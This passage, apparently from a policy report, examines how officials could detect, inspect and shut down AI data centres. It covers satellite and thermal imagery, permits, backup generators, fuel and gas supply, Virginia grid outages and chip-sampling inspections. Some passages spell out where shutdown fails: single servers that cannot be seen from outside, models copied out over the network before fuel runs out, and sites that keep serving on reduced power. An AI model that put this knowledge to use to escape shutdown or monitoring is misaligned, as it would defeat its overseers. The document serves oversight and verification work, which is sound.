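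Some data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside for analysts to count. Amazon's standard design is one example, and it can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

Satellite images also can't show who is using the chips. In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which has more than 200,000 GPUs and is the older of two Memphis data centres built by xAI (now SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records no major change at the site between February and mid-June, apart from some solar panels next to the building. The evidence that a different developer was taking over the GPUs came from the companies' announcement.

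Often there is no announcement. Epoch AI's *QTS Eagle Mountain* covers a second site in the same Utah town, still under construction, with a projected 304 megawatts of IT power. It lists Meta as both owner and user of the chips, but marks each entry "speculative".

### Company claims and satellite images

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that satellite images can't show the GPUs inside a building. It makes the narrower claim that images can be used to check what companies say about their buildings, and offers two case studies.

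The first is a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Khazna, the company building it, announced in October 2024 that work had begun on 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. A free image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground, so the announcement was accurate. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations.

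The image and the press release are eighteen days apart, and Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the Federation acknowledges. But images from late May and June show work continuing on the foundation layers, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna's opening date also moved, from the third quarter of 2025 in the first announcement to December 2026 for the initial phase in the April release. The Federation estimates that going from concept to operation usually takes 18 to 30 months, so the original 15-month schedule already looked optimistic.

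The second case study is Colossus 1. In 2024 the local utility published an annotated image showing one substation of 8 megawatts and the site of another planned for 150. The Federation noticed a third substation, about as large as the planned one, and inferred that it would also supply about 150 megawatts. In May 2025 the utility described an additional 150 megawatts and a new substation to deliver it, for a total of 300. The inference was good, but it depended on the utility having published the capacity of a similar substation nearby. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, which included the true figure but was too wide to distinguish it from 450, for example.

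The images had the greatest effect when people used them to count gas turbines. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines at Colossus 1, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

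The Federation calls the 35 turbines a clear violation, but a photograph can establish only how many there are. Their legality depends on the rules for temporary equipment, which became the subject of a lawsuit at the next site, Colossus 2. That data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its main power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney reports in *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that Mississippi had determined that portable turbines could run there for up to a year without air permits. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued over what it called an unpermitted power plant. Black fabric on the fence hides much of the plant from the road, but it is visible from above, and Cleanview, an energy-data firm, counted about 59 turbines in satellite images from mid-May. By July state regulators had counted 69, more than double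 the number the company had previously acknowledged.

Satellite images also provided a check on Musk's claims about Colossus 2. In January 2026 he announced the launch of the first gigawatt-scale cluster for training AI and said it would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite imagery suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 239 megawatts of IT power for January. At the ratio of site power to IT power that Epoch AI normally assumes for such companies, the whole site would have needed about 335 megawatts, a third of what Musk had claimed. Epoch AI's estimate of IT power rose to 490 megawatts in April and 946 by August, so Musk's gigawatt claim was premature by some months.

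The 239-megawatt figure is better supported than most such figures. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 air-cooled chillers in August 2025. Epoch AI counted 121 in September, and both groups put the cooling at about 200 megawatts. SpaceX later stated in its filing for a stock market listing that the first cluster had about 110,000 GPUs and drew about 210 megawatts. Epoch AI interprets this as the power of the AI servers alone and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239. The chiller estimate was about a sixth lower, which is reasonably close given that one figure came from photographs and the other from the owner's filing.

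### How much warning construction gives

Most large data centres take long enough to build that outsiders can notice them before they open. At Eagle Mountain, Meta's contractors began clearing land in October 2023, and the halls probably opened in December 2025. An official who wanted to question the owner or propose a rule would have had about two years.

Converting an existing building is much faster. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux building in Memphis. Epoch AI dates the start of work to 24 April 2024, and the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents by 2 September, a little over four months later. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are frequent enough to follow work on that timescale, but their pixels are ten metres wide, so they show cleared land and new buildings better than equipment going up beside an old building. Sharp commercial images cost from hundreds to several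 thousand dollars each, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so an analyst needs a reason to order one.

Before the roof goes on, the foundations may also show how many rows of racks the builders are planning. Someone who starts watching after the building is complete can rely only on the equipment outside.

### Heat seen from orbit

An ordinary satellite image shows cooling units, but seldom whether they are running. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, and works at night. SatVu (2025), a British company, released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, and says the image distinguishes active chillers, transformers and electrical yards from dormant ones.

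Thermal imaging could fill the largest gap in Epoch AI's method. An investigator could check whether a supposedly closed hall was still warm, or whether an owner who claimed to be running a full campus was running only one building. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) says the company can detect the day a site goes into service, often before any announcement. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) gives an example from another industry, in which the company's new satellite photographed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced the first products made there from domestic crude.

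SatVu is selling these images, though, and it gives no margin of error for converting heat into megawatts. It also claims that monitoring works regardless of weather, which is hard to accept because thick cloud blocks infrared as well as visible light. The images may also be old. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, the satellite probably took the Rockdale picture in 2023, two years before its release. The satellite failed in December 2023, and its replacement launched in March 2026.

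Rockdale also shows that even a better thermal camera could not distinguish Bitcoin mining from AI computing from heat alone. SatVu did not name the mine, but Space.com notes that Riot Platforms runs one in the town. Bitcoin mining machines, which repeat a simple calculation an enormous number of times, turn their electricity into heat just as AI chips do. Riot Platforms' *Riot Announces Fee Simple Acquisition of Land and First Data Center Lease* (2026) says that the company intends to convert the site's full 700 megawatts for data-centre tenants, starting with 25 megawatts of IT capacity for the chipmaker AMD. By August 2026, the company had delivered that capacity and leased another 191 megawatts to what it called a leading frontier AI lab (Riot Platforms, 2026). Bloomberg identified the lab as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion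 AI deal* (2026). The lab is due to receive 96 megawatts in December 2027 and all 191 by June 2028, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Riot Platforms on $9.1B AI Data Center Lease*.

Suppose SatVu photographs Rockdale again in 2028 and finds 191 megawatts' worth of chillers running hot. The heat could come from AI chips or bitcoin machines. New cooling equipment might suggest a new tenant, because dense AI racks usually need liquid cooling, but the lease is much better evidence.

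### What could pass for an ordinary building

The smallest useful unit of AI hardware is far too small for any of these methods to detect. Epoch AI's figures for September 2024 put Colossus 1 at 100,000 H100-equivalents on 139 megawatts, or 1.39 kilowatts each. The servers alone account for about 1.2 kilowatts per GPU, or roughly 10 kilowatts for a server with eight GPUs. In the table, the number of homes is based on about 1.3 kilowatts per home, the average implied by Gaffney's comparison for the Southaven plant. The number of chillers is based on units like those at Colossus 2, which can each remove about 1.65 megawatts of heat.

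| Hardware | IT power | Homes with the same average use | Chillers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-GPU server | 10 kW | 8 | Less than 1% of one |
| 1,000 GPUs | 1.4 MW | 1,100 | About 1 |
| Meta Eagle Mountain | 133 MW | 105,000 | About 80 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 650,000 | About 500 |

A single server could run in an office or a garage. It would be loud and need a heavy electrical circuit and plenty of ventilation, but nobody looking from outside could tell it from other equipment. A copy of a model small enough to run on one server can therefore operate without leaving any sign that a satellite could detect.

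A thousand GPUs in dense modern racks would fill about 14 cabinets, which fit in one large room. A single rooftop unit could cool them, and many hospitals, cold stores and shopping centres have something similar, so the building would probably look ordinary from above. The utility would know more, because it would have to supply 1.4 megawatts day and night, whereas demand in an office falls in the evening. But factories also run at night, so a steady load would at most give the utility a reason to ask what the power is used for.

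The chillers and substations around a training campus make it recognizable from outside, even when the building itself is an old warehouse, as at Colossus 2.

There is no clear threshold between these cases. The Federation of American Scientists limits its method mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, or about 36,000 to 72,000 H100s, because smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings in cities. But a 10-megawatt site would need about six large chillers, and an analyst with the address could count them in a few minutes. Finding the site without an address is harder, because the analyst would have to search a whole city for six chillers, and other kinds of building have chillers too. The Federation doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centres from images alone without already knowing where to look.

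Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that its directory covered 15% of the AI computing capacity chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Its estimate for 3 December 2026 was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The directory gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, which means much of the remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden. Still, Epoch AI says the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of computing, and a public catalogue may miss them for years.

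A developer could try to avoid detection by dividing a training run among many small buildings. Fifty thousand GPUs would need 50 buildings of a thousand each, with an unremarkable chiller on every roof. The developer would also need fast links between the buildings, 50 electricity contracts and staff who kept the project secret, and the chips would spend more time waiting for data. Serving a finished model doesn't require those links, so observation from outside works best for detecting training and worst for detecting the model's spread afterwards.

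### Documents that make load visible

Documents can reveal a building's purpose, which a photograph can't, because somebody has to state it. American data centres normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the application may include the address, the owner and a blueprint. It also lists the generators, though their capacity is an increasingly poor guide to the size of the largest sites. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* records that a state filing reported the conversion of bitcoin-mining buildings in Denton, Texas, into AI data centres. The site now has an estimated 262 megawatts of IT power.

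These records exist for other reasons, such as controlling pollution or informing investors, so their coverage is a matter of chance. Only some local governments put their permits online. Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of the Abilene campus, with estimates from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. For a smaller site in a country with few public records, it might have only a photograph to work from.

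A law could require operators to report the electricity use of every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power. That is enough for about 360 H100s or 225 B300s, so the law would cover a room of a thousand GPUs that a satellite would miss. It would not cover a single server, and an owner could avoid it by keeping each room just under the limit.

Even an accurate report of electricity use wouldn't show whether the electricity was used for AI, since a bank's servers could use as many megawatt-hours as a chatbot's. The number of racks would help, because a rack of AI chips can draw ten times as much power as an ordinary one, but some scientific supercomputers also draw a lot of power per rack. The rise and fall in power during a training run might be a clearer sign, but the utility would need to measure it every second or so, and the operator could smooth it out with batteries.

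A rule could instead depend on what the customer does with the electricity. A utility might, for example, charge cryptocurrency miners a special rate and require customers to declare whether they mine. The declaration would not distinguish AI from other non-mining uses, such as banking and video. It could also go out of date, as it would at Rockdale when a mining hall became an AI hall on the same grid connection. To learn about AI, the utility would have to ask which chips are installed and who is renting them, and its meter could not confirm either answer.

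## Redundancy: duplicate feeds, backup power and on-site generation

A data centre's redundancy is the spare equipment that keeps it working when something fails, including second power feeds, batteries and diesel generators. The generators that reveal a data centre in permit files also keep it running when the utility cuts the power. Computing may therefore continue after an official persuades the utility to disconnect a site. How long it continues depends on the operator's spare equipment and how much fuel is in the tanks.

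### N, N+1 and 2N

Engineers use N for the number of units a site needs to carry its full load. A site with exactly N generators has no spare. An N+1 site has one more than it needs, and a 2N site has two complete sets, each able to carry the full load alone.

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The BayNet reported that by September 2025 state regulators had issued permits for 5,447 data-centre generators there, with a combined capacity of more than 13.6 gigawatts. That averages about 2.5 megawatts each. A site that draws 100 megawatts, including its cooling, would need 40 generators of that size. The table shows how often the site would be short of power if each generator had a 1% chance of failing when needed.

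| Level | Generators | Chance of a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| N | 40 | 33% |
| N+1 | 41 | 6% |
| 2N | 80 | Practically zero |

The percentages hold only if the generators fail independently. Contaminated fuel or a faulty controller could disable many at once, so spare generators add less reliability than these figures indicate.

The same labels apply to the rest of the power chain. At a fully 2N site, each server has two power supplies, connected through separate cables, batteries and switchgear. If one branch circuit is opened, the other keeps the rack running, so somebody who wanted to stop the rack would have to open both. A second utility feed similarly protects against the loss of one line, though a fault on the wider network can disturb both feeds.

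Some companies also have spare capacity at other sites. According to *Dark Gigawatts*, Occam Edge's analysis of power risks at AI data centres, Meta has cut power to large production regions to test whether its services would recover. If a service passes that test, an official could cut power to an entire production region and users might barely notice.

### From capacitors to generators

When a site loses its utility feed, several kinds of equipment take over in turn:

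1. For the first few thousandths of a second, capacitors in the servers' power supplies keep the current flowing. Capacitors store a small electric charge and can release it almost instantly.
2. The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) detects the missing voltage and feeds the servers from batteries. This takes well under a second.
3. If the grid doesn't return within a few seconds, the control system starts the generators. Diesel engines typically need between ten seconds and a minute to start, reach full speed and synchronise with each other.
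4. Transfer switches disconnect the building from the utility's line and connect it to the generators. The controls usually add the load in steps, because a sudden jump could stall the engines. The batteries then begin to recharge.
5. When the grid recovers, the site switches back, either automatically or when an employee decides that it is safe.

The cooling pumps and chillers need backup power as well, since a densely packed hall can overheat within minutes.

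The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and its *Incident Review* describes three common UPS designs. A centralised UPS typically serves 2 to 5 megawatts of load, while a decentralised design puts a unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in each rack. Both use batteries and normally return the load to the grid soon after a brief disturbance. The third design replaces the batteries with a heavy flywheel that keeps a generator turning until a diesel engine takes over. Staff usually have to reconnect this design to the grid by hand.

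A campus's demand on the grid drops to almost nothing whether it shuts down or switches to generators. An official who has ordered a shutdown therefore can't confirm it from the utility's electricity meter. Checking the chillers is more reliable, because they run for as long as the chips do.

### Fuel for 100 megawatts

The batteries only have to last until the generators are ready. To carry 100 megawatts for five minutes, they must supply:

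100 MW × 5/60 hours ≈ 8.3 MWh

If the generators start within a minute, the site uses about a fifth of that, and the rest leaves time for a second attempt. Running for 48 hours takes 4,800 MWh, or 576 times as much, which is why operators store energy for long outages as diesel. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 37% of it into electricity:

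4,800,000 kWh ÷ 3.7 kWh per litre ≈ 1.3 million litres

A road tanker carries about 30,000 litres, so filling the tanks takes 43 loads. Once the tanks run low, the site needs about 22 tankers a day, or roughly one an hour, to keep running at full power.

This gives outsiders a way to shut down the site. Police could turn the tankers back at the gate, or the fuel supplier could refuse to send them. The operator might have contracts with several suppliers, but all of them would have to deliver to the same address by road.

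Cutting off a site's fuel would take time to work, because a site with full tanks could run for two days after the last delivery. In that time, a ten-gigabit link could send out more than 200 copies of a one-terabyte model, so cutting off the fuel would do little to contain a model unless somebody also cut the network.

The operator could also make the fuel last longer by shutting down most of the site. If demand fell from 100 megawatts to 1, the same 1.3 million litres would last about 200 days, or somewhat less because generators are less efficient at low load. One megawatt can power and cool roughly 600 GPUs, which is far too few to continue a frontier training run but more than enough to serve copies of many finished models. A fuel blockade could therefore stop training within days but leave a small serving operation running for months.

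Air permits limit how long generators may run, but they probably wouldn't help authorities shut down a site in an emergency. About 8,000 of Virginia's 9,000 generators are Tier II, a dirtier type, according to an environmental campaigner quoted in the Royal Examiner's *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Centers’ Polluting Generators*. Virginia allows these to run only in emergencies that are "sudden and reasonably unforeseeable". State guidance issued in September 2025 relaxed this condition, and a planned outage can now qualify if the site gets no more than 14 days' notice and meets some other requirements, according to the National Law Review. If the authorities cut off a site's power without warning, its operator would have a good argument that the generators could lawfully run.

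### What spare equipment reveals

Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) keeps a public list of the permits for these generators, *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (Virginia DEQ, 2026). One permit, for diesel generators at an Amazon data centre (Virginia DEQ, 2025), gives the building's code name, IAD-180, its county, and the name and address of the company's representative, so anyone with questions for the operator would know whom to write to.

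Redundancy is one reason generator permits are a poor guide to a site's size. Eighty 2.5-megawatt generators could serve a 200-megawatt site with no spares or a 100-megawatt site with 2N redundancy. Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, puts the maximum load of its Loudoun data-centre cluster at 4,248 megawatts, less than a third of the generating capacity the state has permitted in the county. Spare units account for some of the gap, but other permits may be for generators not yet installed, and some data centres lie outside the cluster. Permitted capacity is therefore best treated as an upper limit on load.

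Grid authorities are starting to collect better information because they worry about blackouts. According to Occam Edge, Dominion asks large customers how long their batteries and generators can carry the load, how many seconds the transfer to backup power takes, and how much of their computing they can move elsewhere. An official planning a shutdown would want the same information.

PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C., will also keep a registry of customers that need 50 megawatts or more. The registry, which federal regulators approved on 9 October 2026, will record each facility's location, power supply and planned growth in demand, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

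### Three separations in Virginia

Data centres in northern Virginia have disconnected from the grid in large numbers several times since 2024. These events are the best public evidence of what happens when grid power fails for a whole cluster of data centres at once.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt transmission line and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then repeatedly tried to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. Each attempt caused another short circuit. NERC counted six short circuits within 82 seconds, none lasting longer than 66 milliseconds. Each cut the voltage in the area to between 25% and 40% of normal.

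About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them. NERC learned from the owners that many sites have controls that count voltage dips and switch the site to backup power after three within about a minute. The site then stays on backup power until an employee reconnects it. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, some 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

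In the summer of 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Loudoun County. Virginia's environment department told reporters that the data centres it served used backup power for "several days", and a county supervisor, Mike Turner, put it at four or five. Neither said how many megawatts were involved or how the sites reconnected. A site with 48 hours of fuel can't run at full load for four days without a delivery, so tankers probably reached at least some of them. Most outages are far shorter. Virginia's legislative research agency reported that nearly all the outages operators had experienced over two years lasted between one and five hours.

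The largest separation happened at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion. A cable on another 230,000-volt line had pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. The line again tried to reconnect several times. Within half a minute, 2,970 megawatts of data-centre load had left the grid.

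With so much less power flowing through the network after that loss, the voltage rose. This caused data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to switch to their generators. The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, more than half the combined maximum load of the two clusters involved. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, rose to 60.092. PJM reduced the output of power plants and brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

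| Event | Trigger | Load lost to the grid | Time on backup power |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Failed lightning protection | 1,500 MW | Hours, for most of it |
| Summer 2025 | Substation fire | Not reported | Several days |
| July 2026 | Broken cable connection | 3,800 MW | Up to 30 minutes |

In the two line failures, the data centres' own controls disconnected them from the grid, without anyone deciding to, in response to voltage dips much shorter than a blink. Power Magazine notes that such an event doesn't appear as a problem in a data centre's own log. If an official had the utility disconnect the line to a single campus, the equipment there would probably respond the same way before anybody on site knew why.

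However, NERC and PJM measured these events from the grid's side. They know how much demand disappeared and, from the owners, that it moved to backup power, but they don't report how many servers crashed during the switch. Backup systems do fail. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts. Some said that rapid swings in demand during AI training had worn out batteries within months or even weeks, and several described broken cranks in small gas engines. An official could not rely on such a failure to happen when needed.

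Regulators now want data centres to stay connected through short disturbances. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year, and PJM expects minimum requirements for tolerating voltage dips to follow in 2027. These rules should prevent some accidental disconnections from the grid, but they would not stop a site from switching to generators when its line has lost power.

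The Virginia events also show that disconnecting data centres suddenly carries risks for the grid. It coped with the loss of 3,800 megawatts, but NERC warns that larger losses could push frequency and voltage to dangerous levels, and that reconnecting so much load carelessly could also cause problems. If officials wanted to cut off several large campuses at once, the grid operator would have good reason to insist that they do it gradually.

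### Orders to use backup power

In 2026 the US government began allowing grid operators to switch data centres to their own generators to prevent blackouts. In January, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026), Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to be ready to use backup generation at data centres. An emergency order for the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, followed two days later, and on 26 January the Department of Energy (2026) announced orders for PJM and the utility Duke Energy. PJM received more orders during heatwaves in July, and another for 13 to 16 October, when warm weather coincided with maintenance at power plants.

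The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) allowed PJM, the grid operator, to require backup generators to run as a last resort from 3 to 7 July. PJM could do this just before or during the highest level of grid emergency, when it has to start cutting off ordinary customers. Hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment plants and similar facilities were exempt. If PJM used this authority, it had to notify the department within a day and list every backup generator it had directed to run.

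PJM came close to using it on 2 July, when demand reached what was probably a record 168,158 megawatts. It warned large customers in parts of Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C., that they might have to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes. According to Hanson (2026), in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, PJM never gave the instruction. A later order expired on 21 July, and the next morning 3,800 megawatts of data centres switched to backup power without being asked.

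The orders remove load from the grid but leave the computing on. If PJM had given the instruction to the 100-megawatt site, demand on the grid would have fallen by 100 megawatts, which might have kept power on in tens of thousands of homes. The site's computers would have kept running on diesel generators, which would have burned about 27,000 litres of fuel an hour.

The orders also apply only to customers with backup generators, which are the sites hardest to stop by cutting grid power. A data centre without backup power would shut down if it lost the grid. Still, the procedure for using the orders could help in an AI emergency. Grid operators now have a way to warn large data centres at short notice, and a list of the generators used would show which sites could keep running without the grid. The section on shutdown discusses whether anyone could lawfully order a disconnection to stop a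 model.

### Sites that make their own power

Some developers generate most of their own electricity to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. This is called behind-the-meter power, because it doesn't pass through the utility's meter. In July 2026 Occam Edge counted 12 American projects that used or planned to use on-site generation as their main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts announced. Most were not yet operating. A broader count by Cleanview, cited in Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*, included 59 data centres planning about 90 gigawatts of their own power.

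A utility can't cut power to a site it doesn't supply. Some of the 12 projects also use the grid, so a utility could cut part of their power, but the on-site plant would keep at least some of the halls running.

The gas supply is then the obvious place to intervene. A plant producing 100 megawatts at 35% efficiency would burn around 650,000 cubic metres of gas a day. Gas is much bulkier than diesel, so a site normally takes it from a pipeline as needed. Closing the valve would stop the turbines quickly, and the pipeline company could probably do it without entering the site.

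But an off-grid site may have diesel generators too. Vantage, a data-centre company, built gas turbines with diesel backup for a project in Virginia. It made the turbines the main power source after Dominion told it in 2022 that grid power could take up to three years. Axios describes a small off-grid data centre in Virginia that ran on diesel when its gas turbines were out of action for 24 hours. If an official had closed the gas valve there, the site would also have switched to diesel, and the official would have had to wait for the diesel to run out.

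Off-grid sites may also be more prone to accidental outages, because they can't draw power from a wider network. Occam Edge's best-documented example is a campus that Crusoe is building for Microsoft in Abilene, with 900 megawatts of generation for two buildings that each need 336 megawatts for critical equipment. That is about a third more than the critical equipment needs, but Occam Edge estimates that turbines derived from aircraft engines lose roughly a quarter of their output on a 45-degree afternoon. If the campus's plant lost as much, it would have 675 megawatts left for 672 megawatts of critical equipment, and almost nothing for the rest of the site.

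Sudden changes in demand are a further risk. In one setup modelled by the equipment maker Vertiv, changes in load had to stay near 1% per second, or the generators' protection would disconnect the site. At that rate, a full shutdown would take more than a minute and a half. Opening the breakers to half the halls at once might black out the other half too. That would help an official who wanted to shut down the whole site, but not one who wanted to isolate a single tenant.

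Air permits are a slower means of control. They limit which turbines a company may run and for how long. At Colossus 2, for example, the first rented turbines were due to reach Mississippi's twelve-month limit in August 2026. A regulator can refuse to renew a permit or go to court, but the turbines keep running until the company complies or someone enforces the decision.

Refusing permission has the most effect before a site opens. New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline meant to supply fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a planned 2.5-gigawatt Oracle campus. The campus is part of Stargate, the data-centre programme Oracle shares with OpenAI. Axios reported that the decision could contribute to a years-long delay. The official did not need access to the site or have to deal with backup generators, because the campus wasn't running yet.

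## Inspection: what a visit to a data centre can establish

Satellite images and permits can show how much computing a building could hold, but someone has to go inside to see which chips are there. A visitor's findings depend on what the owner lets them touch and what they knew beforehand.

### Being on site, having access, inspecting

A visitor standing at or in a data centre can confirm that the building exists, that it houses computers and, from the noise and hot air, that at least some of them are running. The visitor can also estimate the number of GPUs by counting racks. For example, 700 racks designed to hold 72 GPUs each would hold about 50,000 in total, but a closed cabinet may be empty or full of older machines.

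Access means being able to open the cabinets, follow the cables, read the equipment database or log in, as a data centre's own technicians do every day. It lets a person identify the chips and trace how they are connected.

An inspection uses access to test a claim in a way that would probably expose the claim if it were false. An inspector needs a list to compare the chips with and has to choose which chips to look at. A technician who replaces faulty GPUs may have better access than any inspector, but has no reason to notice that 500 GPUs in the purchase records never arrived.

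| Question | On site | With access | Inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the data centre exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it matches the declaration |
| How many chips does it hold? | A guess from the number of racks | A count of whatever the visitor opens | A count with a known chance of missing a shortfall |
| How are they networked? | Hardly anything | The cables and switch settings | Whether the wiring stays within a declared limit |
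| What are they computing? | Nothing | What the owner's software reports | Part of the answer, from samples of the work |

The last question is the hardest because a GPU looks the same whatever it is computing.

### The declaration and the count

Under Avellar's proposed procedure for inspecting exported chips, the owner first submits the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then check a random sample of serial numbers, take photographs that record the time and place, and report any discrepancies. One obstacle is that the US Commerce Department's records show exporters' past shipments, not what a site holds today, and its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

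*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors check, among other things, the chips' identity and activity logs, signs of tampering, security measures, the site's total computing power, and records of large training runs. It also names the obvious ways to cheat, which are hiding hardware and doctoring the logs.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing, the chance that all *n* chips in the sample are present is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Suppose an owner declares 60,000 chips, roughly the estimate for Meta's Eagle Mountain site.

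| Chips missing | Share of the total | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 600 | 1% | About 300 |
| 60 | 0.1% | About 2,900 |

If each chip takes two minutes to check, one inspector could check 300 in ten hours, but 2,900 would take nearly a hundred hours. A visit can therefore detect a large diversion quickly, but it is a poor way to detect a single missing rack.

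The calculation assumes that inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake. Fortune (2026) reported that American prosecutors had accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and staging thousands of dummies in the warehouse where the real ones were supposed to be. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and another person using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies' boxes. The dummies allegedly then passed a Commerce Department audit. According to Avellar, the indictment also accuses one defendant of posing as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. These are allegations, but checking a larger sample would not fix the weakness they describe, since every dummy could have had a correct sticker.

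Avellar's remedy is to check visitors' and guides' credentials, look for disturbed labels and make sure the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch a chip on and have it sign a random number with its secret key, as in the remote location checks, but inspectors don't need to time the reply. In a warehouse, they could pick a few boxes and ask someone to plug in the servers.

The same steps would make Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's GPUs more convincing. An independent party would take the serial numbers from Nvidia's sales records, choose the sample and collect signed replies. Inspectors would also have to visit all of Megaspeed's sites on the same day, or the company could truck chips from one site to the next and have them counted twice.

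Avellar also suggests that the Commerce Department pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office for inspection. This saves the cost of a visit, and a company that had sold its chips to a smuggler would struggle to get a particular one back. Meeting the deadline is only weak evidence that the chips were where they should be, though. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so an owner who still controlled the chips in China could carry one back and post it from the right address. Doing this once would be easy, but each further request would add to the risk of being caught at customs.

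### Cameras, gates and cables

A chip count is accurate on the day of the visit, but inspectors can rely on it later only if they know whether anyone has moved chips since. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart propose that international inspectors install their own cameras, point them at the chips and monitor everything that passes through the gates. They estimate that cameras could be ready within a year and monitored gates within two.

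Nuclear inspectors already use similar equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) places cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material so that inspectors can see whether anyone has opened them. Avellar adds that each camera should be in view of another, so that anyone who interferes with one appears on the other's recording.

Cameras can also help inspectors limit what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to everything outside. A pod that wrote 100,000 words a second would send out only about 5 megabits a second, which a 100-megabit-per-second link could easily carry. But in training, the pods would have to exchange corrections to the model's weights every few seconds. A full set of corrections for a one-terabyte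 model is also about a terabyte, which would take 22 hours to send through that link.

Inspectors could check this arrangement by examining the switches and cables, and the cameras would show whether anybody added a cable later. Nobody would need to read the owner's code or make a new chip. The limit would hinder legitimate work, though, because a link that is fast enough for text may be too slow for images and video. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the limit might stop working if developers change how they train models. Researchers are working on training methods that exchange corrections less often, and inspectors would have to make the link slower with each improvement.

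### Sampling the work

To find out what the chips actually computed, inspectors would have to check a record of the work. Scher and Thiergart describe a method based on re-running parts of it, and Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, describe a similar scheme with more protection for secrets. Put together, the procedure looks like this:

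1. The operator keeps a register of every job, including which chips ran it and for how long.
2. While a job runs, a trusted device computes a short string from its code and data, called a cryptographic commitment. The string reveals nothing about the data, but if the operator later hands over different data, the string won't match.
3. Inspectors choose some pieces of work at random.
4. The operator sends the code, weights and data for those pieces to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and checked.
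5. The neutral data centre compares the material with the commitment, runs the work again and reports only whether the results match.
6. Inspectors add up the verified chip-hours and compare them with the total that the site's chips could have delivered.

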